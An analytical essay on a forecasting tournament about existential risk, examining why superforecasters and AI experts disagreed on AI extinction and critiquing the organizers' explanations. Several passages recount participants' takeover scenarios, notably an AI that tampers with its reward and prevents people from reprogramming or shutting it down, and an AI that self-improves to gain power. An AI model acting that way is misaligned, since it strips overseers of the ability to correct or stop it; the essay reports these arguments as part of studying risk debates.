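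The labels "expert" and "superforecaster" are also a less reliable guide to a person's knowledge than they seem. Peter McCluskey, whom Astral Codex Ten describes as one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with in the tournament. Another participant believed that FRI had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. These are two people's recollections, but they show how comparing the two groups' forecast changes can mislead. A superforecaster who had already studied the case for AI risk would have had little to learn from the experts, so his unchanged forecast would not mean that he had ignored them.

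Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part, and he suspects that very worried experts also stayed away. Both groups would probably have been hard to persuade, and if they had joined, an even smaller share of participants might have changed their minds. The tournament may therefore overstate how far debate would move superforecasters and experts in general, though three refusals are too few to show by how much.

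### A question on which the forecasts moved

The participants did change their forecasts on one of the shorter-run questions, which asked how much money a developer would spend on the largest AI training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered theirs and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The organizers had hoped to see the same convergence on extinction.

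The superforecasters' final median for 2024 was $35 million, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. This was far too low. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. His figure may include more than a single run, but it is nearly three times the superforecasters' forecast, and developers still had more than a year and a half to spend more. The superforecasters' small increase therefore improved their forecast, while the experts' larger cut made theirs worse. One reader of the working paper thought the experts' forecasts looked too low even before the discussion and much worse after it.

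FRI's working paper records the arguments for low forecasts (less than $40 million for 2024, less than $110 million for 2030 and no more than $200 million for 2050). Some participants argued that the cost of training had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Others thought costs were rising but could not keep rising at that rate for long. Participants also argued that developers would not need to spend more, because computing would get cheaper, better algorithms would do more with the same hardware, and a shortage of training text would keep language models small. They also pointed out that major companies were cutting costs.

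These arguments were sensible in 2022, and someone who had forecast a much higher figure could reasonably have been persuaded by them. They still led to a bad forecast. Training GPT-4 cost about as much as the low forecasters expected anyone to spend on a training run by 2030. Participants also argued that companies might keep their most expensive runs secret. That was a poor reason to lower a forecast, because the question did not require the run to be public, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if there was no authoritative source.

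It is less clear how many experts changed their minds, because few people forecast the shorter-run questions both early and late. More people answered these questions as the tournament went on, and a median can move when people join or leave. Suppose three experts begin with forecasts of $50 million, $100 million and $300 million. Two more then read the discussion and enter $30 million and $40 million. The median falls from $100 million to $50 million, although none of the first three has changed a forecast. The discussion may have influenced the newcomers, but nobody can tell without earlier forecasts from them.

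One commenter took the low forecasts as a sign of groupthink among the superforecasters, who may have learned from past tournaments to defer to each other. That could explain why their forecasts stayed low. But the experts made the larger revision, so if deference was the cause, some experts must have deferred to people with better forecasting records. That is usually a good policy, but on this question the experts would have done better to keep their original forecasts.

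They might also have done better to trust trends more. When FRI later scored the questions that had resolved, the participants' median forecasts did not outperform simple trend extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity will keep changing as it has in the past. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes the success of such methods partly to slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Training costs were not slow-moving, but here too some participants had reached a low forecast by arguing that a trend would stop.

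The experts lowered their forecasts of both training costs and the risk of extinction caused by AI. They were wrong about costs, so we can't take the fall in their extinction forecast from 6% to 3% as a sign that they had learned something true from the discussion. They may still have been right to become less worried, because extinction depends on much more than how much developers spend.

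## What the two sides argued and how participants describe the exchange

Each team wrote joint rationales giving its members' reasons for high and low forecasts. Hadshar summarizes the ones on AI catastrophe and AI extinction and quotes nine teams. The quotations show whether an argument supported a high or low forecast, but usually not whether an expert or a superforecaster made it. Some experts probably gave low forecasts, and some superforecasters, like McCluskey, were among the more worried participants.

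### When advanced AI will arrive

Much of the debate concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. One team argued that a disaster on this scale would probably require AGI, so anyone who expected AGI to come late had a reason to forecast a low risk.

Low forecasters doubted that developers could reach AGI by making existing kinds of models larger and training them on more data. One team thought AGI would take at least one new paradigm and probably a few, and that nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come. Another expected sabotage to slow AGI down, because governments, criminals and protesters would have reasons to attack it. Researchers had already shown that an attacker can corrupt the data that image and speech recognition systems learn from.

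High forecasters pointed to recent results such as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. One forecaster listed four systems from 2022 that wrote text, solved mathematics problems, wrote computer programs and generated images. This forecaster thought most machine learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022. On this view, only someone very sure of their own theory of intelligence could say after such surprises that AGI was still far away. The low forecasters answered that success at particular tasks is not general intelligence. One team argued this while accepting that AI had beaten many expert predictions in particular domains.

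The dispute over timing accounts for only part of the gap on extinction. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, FRI wrote that the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow. The two groups also gave nearly the same forecasts of AI scores on three standard tests in 2030. After the tournament, FRI asked participants how likely extinction from AI would be if AGI arrived by 2070, and how likely it would be if world output in some year by 2070 exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. The table shows the median answers that Hadshar reports and the gap between the groups, calculated as a ratio. The unconditional forecasts differ from the tournament's final medians because they cover only the people who answered this survey.

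| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if the jump in output by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if the jump in output by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

If extinction from AI by 2100 required AGI by 2070, a forecaster's unconditional forecast would equal the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction given AGI. The medians would then imply about a 23% chance of AGI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 33% for the AI experts. The experts' figure is one and a half times as high, but their forecast of extinction given AGI is six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. This calculation is rough because it treats group medians as one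 person's forecasts and because so few AI experts answered.

The gap was much smaller for 2200. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters placed two-thirds of the risk before 2200 in the years after 2100, while the experts placed a seventh there. Many superforecasters seem to have thought that even an AI able to replace human workers would take a long time to become deadly.

### Whether AI could kill nearly everyone

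One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against human extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. An AI at war with humanity would have reason to fight the people who could switch it off, but not remote villagers in Papua New Guinea. One team compared these villagers to raccoons, which an AGI would also have no reason to exterminate. Even an AI that wanted to use human bodies as raw material would probably not search every small island for them.

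Low forecasters also expected people to fight back. They argued that an AI would need control of mines, chip supplies and robots before it could kill everyone. While it was acquiring them, the United States, Russia, China and other military powers would probably try to destroy it.

The high forecasters' best answer was that an AI could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else, without needing to hunt anyone. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another pointed out that computers run best at lower temperatures than people need, so an AI might cool the Earth to suit its servers. The islanders would then die along with everyone else, even if the AI was indifferent to them.

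High forecasters also listed weapons an AI might use, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and self-replicating nanobots, and added that an AGI could invent technologies nobody has thought of yet. One team replied that producing a pathogen takes many laboratory experiments as well as intelligence, and that an AI might need the cooperation of the people it meant to kill. Another team thought AI might help defenders as much as attackers, for instance by speeding up countermeasures to a bioweapon, although manufacturing enough vaccine would still take time.

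The side-effect scenarios answer the argument about remote peoples, but they require an AI with far more power over the physical world than it would need to release a virus. Someone who doubts that AI will ever have that much power has no reason to raise their forecast because of these scenarios, so the disagreement about remote islands depended on a disagreement about how capable AI could become. High forecasters thought an AI that could do AI research could gain that power by making itself more capable, using its new abilities to gain more resources, and repeating the process faster than people could respond.

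### Why an AI would want to

Forecasters with low estimates of the risk asked what an AI would gain by killing people. They argued that a vastly superior AI might see humans as ants, a nuisance at worst, or might prefer to control them because they are useful. If it wanted raw materials, it could find far more in space, where a machine would have advantages over people.

One team's AI expert argued that an advanced AI could endanger humanity without any ill will. Developers train some AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good performance. If an advanced AI came to pursue as much reward as possible, it would usually find it easier to tamper with the source of the reward than to do the work. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. Foreseeing this, the AI could protect its reward only by making sure that nobody was able to interfere. The team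 thought this would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

The remark about ants does not address this argument, in which the AI attacks people to protect its reward. The point about resources in space does not address it either, because the people who might shut the AI down are on Earth. A low forecaster could give a better reply by denying that training would produce an AI that wants reward for its own sake, or by saying that developers would notice the tampering while they could still stop it. None of the low forecasters Hadshar quotes disputes a particular step of the argument.

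### Whether people would stop it

Two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether governments would let AI control nuclear weapons. In one, a low forecaster argued that governments would have no reason to, since unavoidable delays in nuclear warfare would make faster decisions useless and an AI that misread its sensors could start a war. In the other, high forecasters noted that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack. They argued that commanders might give AI a larger part in the decision because they wrongly thought it less likely than a person to launch by mistake. Both sides thought handing over control would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether governments would recognize the danger.

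The two sides also disagreed about regulation. Forecasters with low risk estimates expected governments to regulate AI if it became a threat. One suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering research in safer directions. Forecasters with high risk estimates thought that companies would put profit first and that people would discount such a strange threat. One added that people who may die of cancer or in a car accident have little attention to spare for a danger to everyone.

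One team's low forecasters reasoned that AI safety research was so popular that it would keep growing and might produce breakthroughs. They also argued that forecasters tend to underrate defence when they have no past cases to go by. A high forecaster in another team cited a tournament run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The forecaster admitted that this was isolated evidence. Others argued that steady progress might not be enough, because developers who unexpectedly created AGI might have few chances to correct a mistake.

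### How much weight precedent deserves

Low forecasters relied heavily on the historical record. One team noted that even on a generous reading of past frequencies, an event that killed a tenth of humanity, let alone nearly all of it, would be very improbable. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades rather than within the five years the definition requires.

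Several teams also mentioned forecasts of imminent AGI that had not come true, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), his account of taking part, McCluskey recalls that sceptics brought up earlier technologies, such as the internet, that had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. He could see why someone who followed AI through news headlines would think that people had been overhyping it for 75 years. He believed that people had recently begun to underestimate it instead, but in 2022 he could articulate little evidence for this.

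High forecasters pointed to a different precedent, the rapid growth of computing power and AI capabilities. Both records were real, but they bear on different steps of the argument. Failed predictions of AGI are a reason to expect it later, but they are little help in judging how dangerous it would be. The absence of past extinctions is also weak evidence about AGI, because no earlier generation had AGI and because nobody would be alive to make forecasts if humanity had already died out.

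### Facts, definitions and trust

Some of these disputes were about facts that evidence could settle within a few years, such as whether armed forces are giving AI more responsibility or whether safety research is keeping up. Others, such as whether an AGI would resist being shut down, were also factual, but there was no AGI to observe in 2022. McCluskey thought much of the disagreement was over how to interpret progress that both sides could see. Sceptics took a better test score to mean that developers had optimized a system for a narrow task, while people who were more worried saw it as a sign of growing general intelligence.

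The threshold of 5,000 survivors led to a dispute about definitions, because someone who expected AI to overthrow every government but leave 50,000 islanders alive should forecast a 0% chance of extinction. One reader of Hadshar's post wondered what participants would have said about a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The arguments about deserts and remote tribes give no reason to think that outcome less likely.

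But the threshold cannot explain much of the gap between the groups, because both used the same definition. The AI experts' median forecast for AI catastrophe was also more than five times the superforecasters', and the survival of remote tribes makes no difference to that question.

A definition can still greatly change a single forecast. On a question about future births, McCluskey gave a 50% chance of reaching 30 billion. His answer would have been closer to 10^50 if he had counted the "transhuman" beings he considers descendants of humanity. One expert who commented on McCluskey's account found that people misread the questions despite FRI's long definitions.

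Participants also disagreed about whom to trust. One team argued that AI had no real experts and that forecasters should therefore give less weight to people who expected AGI soon. Two of its members singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as overconfident and often wrong. Such arguments can be reasonable, but they don't address the other side's reasons.

### The exchange over Toby Ord's estimate

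Karger, who read the discussions as they took place, described to Rodriguez and Harris one kind of exchange that went back and forth without progress. An expert would say he was basing his forecast on the figures in Toby Ord's book. A superforecaster would reply that these were "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence, and would ask why anyone should trust them.

The superforecaster had a point, because the expert could not simply apply Ord's estimate to a question about extinction by 2100. Ord gave a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and he defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that includes futures in which many people survive.

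But an informed person's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.5% and thinks a careful scholar would be twice as likely to arrive at an estimate like Ord's if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. Learning of his estimate should double her odds, to about 1%, which is still well below the 6% at which the AI experts began. If she thinks he was equally likely to arrive at it either way, she should not change her forecast.

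She should also count Ord's opinion only once. If ten experts forecast high because they have all read the same book, she has learned one person's judgment and how popular it is. This was a problem in the tournament because FRI's background material on the AI questions listed earlier estimates, including Ord's. One commenter counted seven estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to these figures. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others treated estimates like Ord's as the extreme view and did not want to go higher.

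Another participant thought that roughly an eighth of his group had borrowed a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies them. The participant worried that people who cannot imagine a step clearly tend to give it a probability near 50%. Four such steps multiply to about 6%, regardless of the actual risk from AI. If many of the experts based their forecasts on Ord or Carlsmith, the group made fewer independent judgments than it had forecasters. The superforecasters saw the same background material and still began at a median of 0.5%, so the listed estimates did not determine everyone's answer.

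The superforecaster's doubt about trusting a philosopher's forecast for 2100 applies equally to superforecasters, whose successful forecasts mostly concerned the next year or two. Neither side had a record of accurate forecasts over 80 years. The expert could have advanced the discussion by giving Ord's reasons instead of his number, and the superforecaster could have asked for them. They could then have examined a specific question, such as whether an AI would resist being shut down.

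### Exchanges that changed a forecast

Karger also saw exchanges that went well. One participant would tell another that he was forgetting a key fact, and the second would agree and revise his forecast up or down. Karger offers these only as anecdotes, without a count, but other participants remember similar cases.

McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. He referred this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. One commenter later objected that this work is only part of the answer. Pearl's methods can estimate the size of an effect once someone has specified what may cause what, but learning that structure from raw data remains difficult.

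McCluskey made a much larger revision to his forecast of extinction from causes outside human control. He had relied on Ord's book and forecast 0.01% by 2100. Then someone suggested an alien invasion, and the organizers confirmed that it would count. McCluskey raised his forecast to 2%, mainly because he thought some alien police force within about ten light years might become nervous about humanity's ability to settle other systems. This 200-fold increase was far larger than any change in the medians for AI. It shows that one comment could move a participant a long way, though few people would consider the new forecast more accurate.

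The expert who commented on McCluskey's account remembered persuading "quite a few people" to raise their forecasts by mentioning considerations they had missed and clarifying what the questions meant. He accepted that this had not changed the forecasts much overall.

These successful exchanges each concerned a specific claim that the other person could check or think through without first deciding whom to trust. But a forecast of AI extinction depends on many such claims, and conceding one may change the forecast very little. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 50% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2100, an 8% chance that such an AI would turn against humanity, and a 10% chance that it would then kill nearly everyone, for a forecast of 0.4%. If someone persuades her that capable AI is 80% likely, her forecast rises only to 0.64%, about a fifth of the experts' final median. McCluskey suspected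 that the person he had persuaded about causality had other doubts of the same kind that never came up.

### What participants wrote afterwards

McCluskey thought the first round of persuasion was moderately productive, but that further discussion added very little after a couple of weeks. The persuasion stages went on for nearly three months. Towards the end, the teams wrote up their arguments on shared pages and read each other's. He found that the other teams' arguments rarely contained anything important that his own team had overlooked.

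He blamed part of this on the number of questions. There were 59, and FRI asked each participant to focus on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of the long-run risk. His examples were when an AGI with the wrong goals would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. A biology expert who took part also thought fewer questions would have been better.

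The website made discussion harder. McCluskey had to go through many pages to find new comments, and forecasts often stayed hidden from others because the forecasters had entered something in the wrong order. Another participant remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. He had once spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast, and found other people's notes hasty and tiring to read. He never felt connected to his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and suggested teams of three to five instead.

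Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects. He had often changed his mind in good conversations, but was not sure he had ever had one in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and arrange calls, though he recognized that calls would have been hard to organize and made the exchanges harder for researchers to analyse.

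Participants had been working for months by the time superforecasters and experts met. One participant thought that fatigue and weaker incentives had contributed to the lack of agreement, especially since FRI no longer required anyone to post. The same participant wondered whether the first team stage had created loyalties that made each side more stubborn. They thought other causes mattered more than fatigue, including biases that led experts to overestimate the risks and superforecasters to underestimate them.

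Other participants complained about the quality of the answers. One, who signed as Dogiv, remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Someone else forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. But another participant, sclmlw, thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages, when many others had lost interest.

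The two sides made the same complaint about each other's knowledge. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, and he could not get many superforecasters to look closely enough at recent progress to see why he took it seriously. A more sceptical participant thought that most of those worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the best criticisms of their view. They could both be right, in which case many of the participants who failed to persuade each other knew too little to make the strongest case for their own side.

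McCluskey also suspected mild peer pressure against the experts. By his count, 88 superforecasters answered the AI extinction question, compared with 27 AI experts and 44 other experts. The biology expert admitted to having nothing to contribute on AI and going along with what everyone else predicted. Some forecasters may therefore have moved towards the majority without being persuaded by any argument, which is another possible reason the AI experts' median fell.

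### Whether the engagement was too thin

Karger concedes that the tournament may not have been well designed to produce agreement, because nobody guided the disagreements. He says the organizers assumed that bringing people together this way would lead them to converge.

This supports the objection that the participants did not engage closely enough to change their minds. In the exchange over Ord, for example, a moderator could have helped by asking the expert for Ord's reasons. Participants had access to the other side's comments for four months, but they didn't necessarily spend that time arguing. Someone who read the discussion for an hour a week, across 15 or more questions, would have spent about an hour on each.

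The rationales suggest, however, that ignorance of the opposing case was not the whole problem. Teams recorded arguments for both high and low forecasts, often with replies, so anyone who read them could see the main considerations. McCluskey's experience of diminishing returns also suggests that more time in the same format would have achieved little, though a better format might have worked. The Forecasting Research Institute tried closer engagement in a later experiment, but *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that neither side moved substantially there either. Karger and colleagues instead look for the cause in the limits of human reasoning.

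The recollections come from roughly a dozen of the 169 participants, who chose to write about the tournament, mostly after FRI published its results in July 2023. They already knew that few people had changed their minds, and some were answering a question about why, so they may have more easily remembered the parts that seemed to explain that result. ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime, which may have made the sceptics' 2022 arguments seem weaker in memory than they did at the time.

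Participants can describe what they saw reliably and still misunderstand how the tournament worked. McCluskey, for example, mistakenly wrote that FRI scored long-run forecasts by how closely they matched other participants' median. Reciprocal scoring did not reward the forecasts participants gave as their own beliefs. Anyone who shared McCluskey's understanding had a reason to move towards the median they expected, which should have brought the forecasts closer together.

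When several participants independently describe the same problem, such as long delays or too many questions, we can be fairly confident that it was common. Their accounts can also show that some participants were careless and that some changed their minds after an argument, but we can't use them to determine how many did either, or whether more conversation would have closed the gap. To test the effect of more conversation, FRI would have had to give some participants calls and moderators, leave others with comment threads, and compare how far each group's forecasts moved.

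## The organizers' explanation: a search for confirming evidence

When Karger and colleagues published their working paper in 2023, they had no explanation for how little the forecasts had moved. In the abstract, they asked why neither group had responded to the other's estimates of AI extinction risk, and why rational people with incentives to persuade each other had not converged after months of debate. In the 2025 journal version, they suggest that participants looked for evidence that they were already right, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody was likely to prove them wrong.

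Tetlock and his co-authors had worried about slow feedback before the tournament began, so the idea was not entirely an afterthought. But the organizers proposed the explanation when they already knew that few people had changed their minds, so that result can't test it. They offer two other findings as tests, both about the participants most worried about AI.

### Two models of a forecaster

Karger and colleagues compare two kinds of forecaster. The first is a Bayesian, who follows Bayes' rule and adjusts her odds according to the strength of the evidence. She gives evidence the same weight whether or not it supports what she already thinks, and she treats other people's forecasts as evidence. Two ideal Bayesians who started with the same assumptions, knew each other's forecasts and trusted each other's reasoning could not keep disagreeing.

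Karger and colleagues write that, on this model, it would be puzzling that neither side materially moved the other. But they also describe the clues about distant futures as elusive, which makes the lack of movement less puzzling. A superforecaster might put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.5% and then read an argument that she thinks is 1.2 times as likely to come up if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Her forecast should rise to 0.6%. Ten independent arguments of that strength would take her to 3%, the AI experts' final median. But if the ten are versions of one argument, she should stay near 0.6%, and if she finds five arguments of that strength on each side, she should end up back at 0.5%. A perfectly Bayesian superforecaster could therefore read the discussion for four months and hardly move. The superforecasters and experts also began with very different assumptions, so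 they would not necessarily agree.

The second kind of forecaster is boundedly rational. He has limited time, attention and memory, so he relies on shortcuts, such as looking for support for what he already believes. He might skim an ally's rationale and agree with it, but check an opponent's line by line until he finds a mistake. Karger and colleagues think people do this more as the risk of embarrassment falls. A participant who forecast the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 would learn the answer within about two years, and his bonus depended on it, so he had much more reason to be careful with that forecast than with one about 2100.

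This second model predicts that people will hardly change their minds on long-run questions, whatever they read. It also predicts that people with strong opinions will sound more moderate on questions where their answers will soon be checked. If they mainly notice arguments they agree with, they may also overestimate how many people share their opinion.

### Extreme forecasts for the distant future

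Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the working paper's related finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

This is what one would expect if the prospect of feedback restrained people's opinions. The forecasts of training costs give the idea some further support. They did converge after discussion, and many of the same people were arguing on the same website as on the extinction question. People may have listened more carefully on training costs because they knew someone would score those forecasts. But this is only one question, and few people forecast it both early and late.

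Two people can reason equally carefully and agree about the next few years but still disagree widely about 2100, which is a problem for the test. In the table below, two forecasters predict a measure of AI capability that stands at 100 in 2022. One expects it to grow by 10 units a year and the other by 10% a year.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2030 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10 units a year | 100 | 120 | 180 | 880 |
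| Grows by 10% a year | 100 | 121 | 214 | about 169,000 |

The two forecasters' forecasts differ by less than 1% for 2024, by about a fifth for 2030, and by a factor of almost 200 for 2100. Neither forecaster has ignored any evidence, and the data up to 2024 would hardly favour one over the other. Someone who saw only the forecasts would find the second forecaster extreme about the long run but ordinary about the short run, as Karger and colleagues found for the proponents of AI risk.

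Karger has endorsed an explanation of this sort. In a 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said there was significant evidence that people disagree about AI risk because they have different long-run expectations, which their short-run forecasts do not explain. He was discussing a later experiment with different participants, but the pattern is the same, and it can arise without anyone looking for confirming evidence.

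If the organizers chose the strong proponents for their high forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, regression to the mean would make them look less extreme on almost any other question. The comparison would be more informative if the proponents were also extreme on other long-range questions about AI that weren't used to select them.

The two groups also differed widely on some short-range forecasts, at least as ratios. The AI experts' final median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for 2100. This isn't strong evidence against the organizers' explanation, because surviving until 2030 wouldn't embarrass anyone who had forecast a 0.02% chance of extinction. But it does mean that a forecast's date alone doesn't determine whether it can be checked. A forecaster risks embarrassment only if the likely outcomes would make one answer look clearly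 worse than another, as they would for a forecast of the cost of a training run.

### Guesses about other people's forecasts

Karger and colleagues also report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The organizers take this as a further sign that participants looked for evidence confirming their own views. Proponents who have mostly read and remembered arguments for high risk may assume that everyone else finds those arguments equally convincing.

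The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinion. Some of this tendency is reasonable. If a hundred people each draw ten balls from the same large urn, someone who draws eight red balls should give a higher estimate of how many red balls the others drew than someone who draws two. Similarly, an expert who finds the evidence for AI risk alarming has some reason to expect that others who have seen it are alarmed too.

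That defence gets weaker as the tournament goes on. In June, a proponent had to guess what the others thought. By October, he had been able to read their forecasts and rationales for months, so if he still greatly overestimated the forecasts, he was overlooking information that was easy to find. The overestimates would therefore be much better evidence for the organizers' explanation if they lasted until the final stage than if they occurred only in the first.

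The Forecasting Research Institute found a related pattern among the participants as a whole. Those who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. According to the institute's post on X, this was true of both superforecasters and experts. The pattern might seem to suggest that the people who understood the debate best were the least worried, and that the low forecasts are therefore more likely to be right.

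But the scoring could produce this pattern even if nobody understood anyone else. The next table shows three forecasters who assume that everyone agrees with them and so predict their own figure for both groups. The true medians are the final ones for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The middle column adds up the squared errors in percentage points, in line with the tournament's payment rule. The last column does the same with the natural logarithms of the forecasts, so that a forecast ten times too high is penalized as much as one ten times too low.

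| Own forecast, used as the prediction for both groups | Squared error in percentage points | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 141.5 | 12.1 |

The person at 1% does best by either measure only because his forecast lies between the two medians. He doesn't have to know more about AI or the other participants. The person at 10% does far worse than the person at 0.1% when errors are measured in percentage points, so low forecasts automatically go with accurate predictions. He does slightly better when errors are measured in logarithms. Testing whether the less worried participants really understood the others better would require comparing people with the same forecast, or at least repeating the analysis in logarithms.

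Intersubjective accuracy may be a sign of forecasting skill. Hadshar notes that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to forecast short-range questions well, though it is unclear whether they do better on long-range ones. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the short-run questions that had resolved, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. If the people who predicted others' forecasts well were less worried because they were better forecasters, we would expect the more accurate forecasters to be less worried too.

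A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also doubted that better forecasters give lower estimates of AI risk. He noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety, the forecasting website Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done well in a contest run by the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed it because his own estimate was high.

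### The same tests for the least worried

Both tests of the explanation concern people who were very worried about AI, but the explanation isn't specific to them. A superforecaster who put the risk at one in a million also expected no feedback before 2100, and could also read the rationales looking for reasons to dismiss the other side. In their abstract, Karger and colleagues report no matching result for people with very low forecasts. Without one, the evidence could explain only why the most worried participants held to their forecasts, not why the superforecasters did.

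A fair comparison is also difficult because probabilities cannot go below zero. A 20% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is almost 20 percentage points above the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, while an estimate of 0.001% is less than 0.4 points below it. By ratio, however, the low estimate is further from the median, differing by a factor of 380 rather than about 53. If the organizers measured extremity in percentage points, they could hardly have found any extreme sceptics, however stubborn the sceptics were.

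The same limit affects predictions of other people's forecasts. A participant can underestimate a median of 3% by at most three percentage points but can overestimate it by up to 97. A sceptic who assumes that the experts agree with him will therefore look only slightly mistaken in percentage points, even if he has misunderstood them completely. To test both groups fairly, the organizers would need to use ratios or logarithms and check whether sceptics underestimated the experts by as large a factor as proponents overestimated everyone else.

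Neither test directly measures how people handled evidence. The tournament may have produced better data for this, because participants voted for the comments and explanations from their teammates that they found most useful. If people were looking for confirmation, they should have voted mainly for comments that supported their own forecasts, and more so on questions about 2100 than on questions about 2024. Some of that preference would appear even without a search for confirmation, since people who find an argument convincing will both vote for it and agree with it. But a much stronger preference on the long-run questions would be evidence for the part of the explanation about receding feedback, and we could check for it among both sceptics and proponents.

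### Fear of AI and fear of other risks

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its announcement that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also gave higher estimates, on average, of biological risks and nuclear weapon use. This makes it hard to explain the whole disagreement by different models of AI progress, because someone who expects AI capabilities to grow exponentially has no obvious reason to worry more about nuclear weapons.

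Karger thinks the cause may be a difference in outlook. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he suggested that people may disagree about how fragile or resilient the world is, or about whether regulators generally respond well to danger. A person who expects governments to fail at controlling pathogens will probably expect them to fail at controlling AI. The commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement who suspected that the experts were unusually open to new ideas also guessed that the participants most concerned about AI would score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. He reasoned that neurotic people tend to see the world as dangerous, and suggested that this would also explain why the most and least worried participants agreed about the 45 shorter-run questions, most of which were not about danger to humanity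 as a whole.

Some of the correlation could also come from connections between the risks. In the same interview, Karger mentions that AI could make biological weapons more dangerous, and that a war between major powers could lead them to invest heavily in AI. A forecaster who believed both would be right to raise several forecasts together. This would look like general pessimism in the data, although it depends on specific claims that another participant could dispute.

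The nuclear forecasts suggest that the experts were not all repeating the views of effective altruists. Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over about a century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. The nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure, even though extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. A commenter on the announcement found this surprising because so many of the experts had attended effective altruist meetups. The higher forecast fits the idea that experts were more pessimistic in general, but the tournament had only 12 nuclear specialists, and they may have differed from the other experts.

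General pessimism had limits, however, since the experts nearly agreed with the superforecasters on extinction from causes outside human control, at about 0.004% by 2100. The length of human history leaves little room for disagreement here. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 0.004% is about one chance in two million per year. At that rate, humanity would have had about an 86% chance of surviving its first 300,000 years, which is compatible with our still being here. At one chance in 10,000 per year, surviving that long would have been extremely unlikely. This argument calls for a little caution, because if a species like ours had died out early, nobody would be around to record it. Even so, it gives pessimists and optimists a common starting point that they lack for AI.

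The groups' agreement about natural risks makes it harder to attribute their disagreement elsewhere entirely to missing feedback. Participants were no more likely to be corrected on a question about asteroids in 2100 than on one about AI in 2100, and they were equally free to give any figure they liked. If a lack of feedback were enough to cause disagreement, the groups should have disagreed about natural risks as well. They disagreed where the evidence was both ambiguous and slow to arrive.

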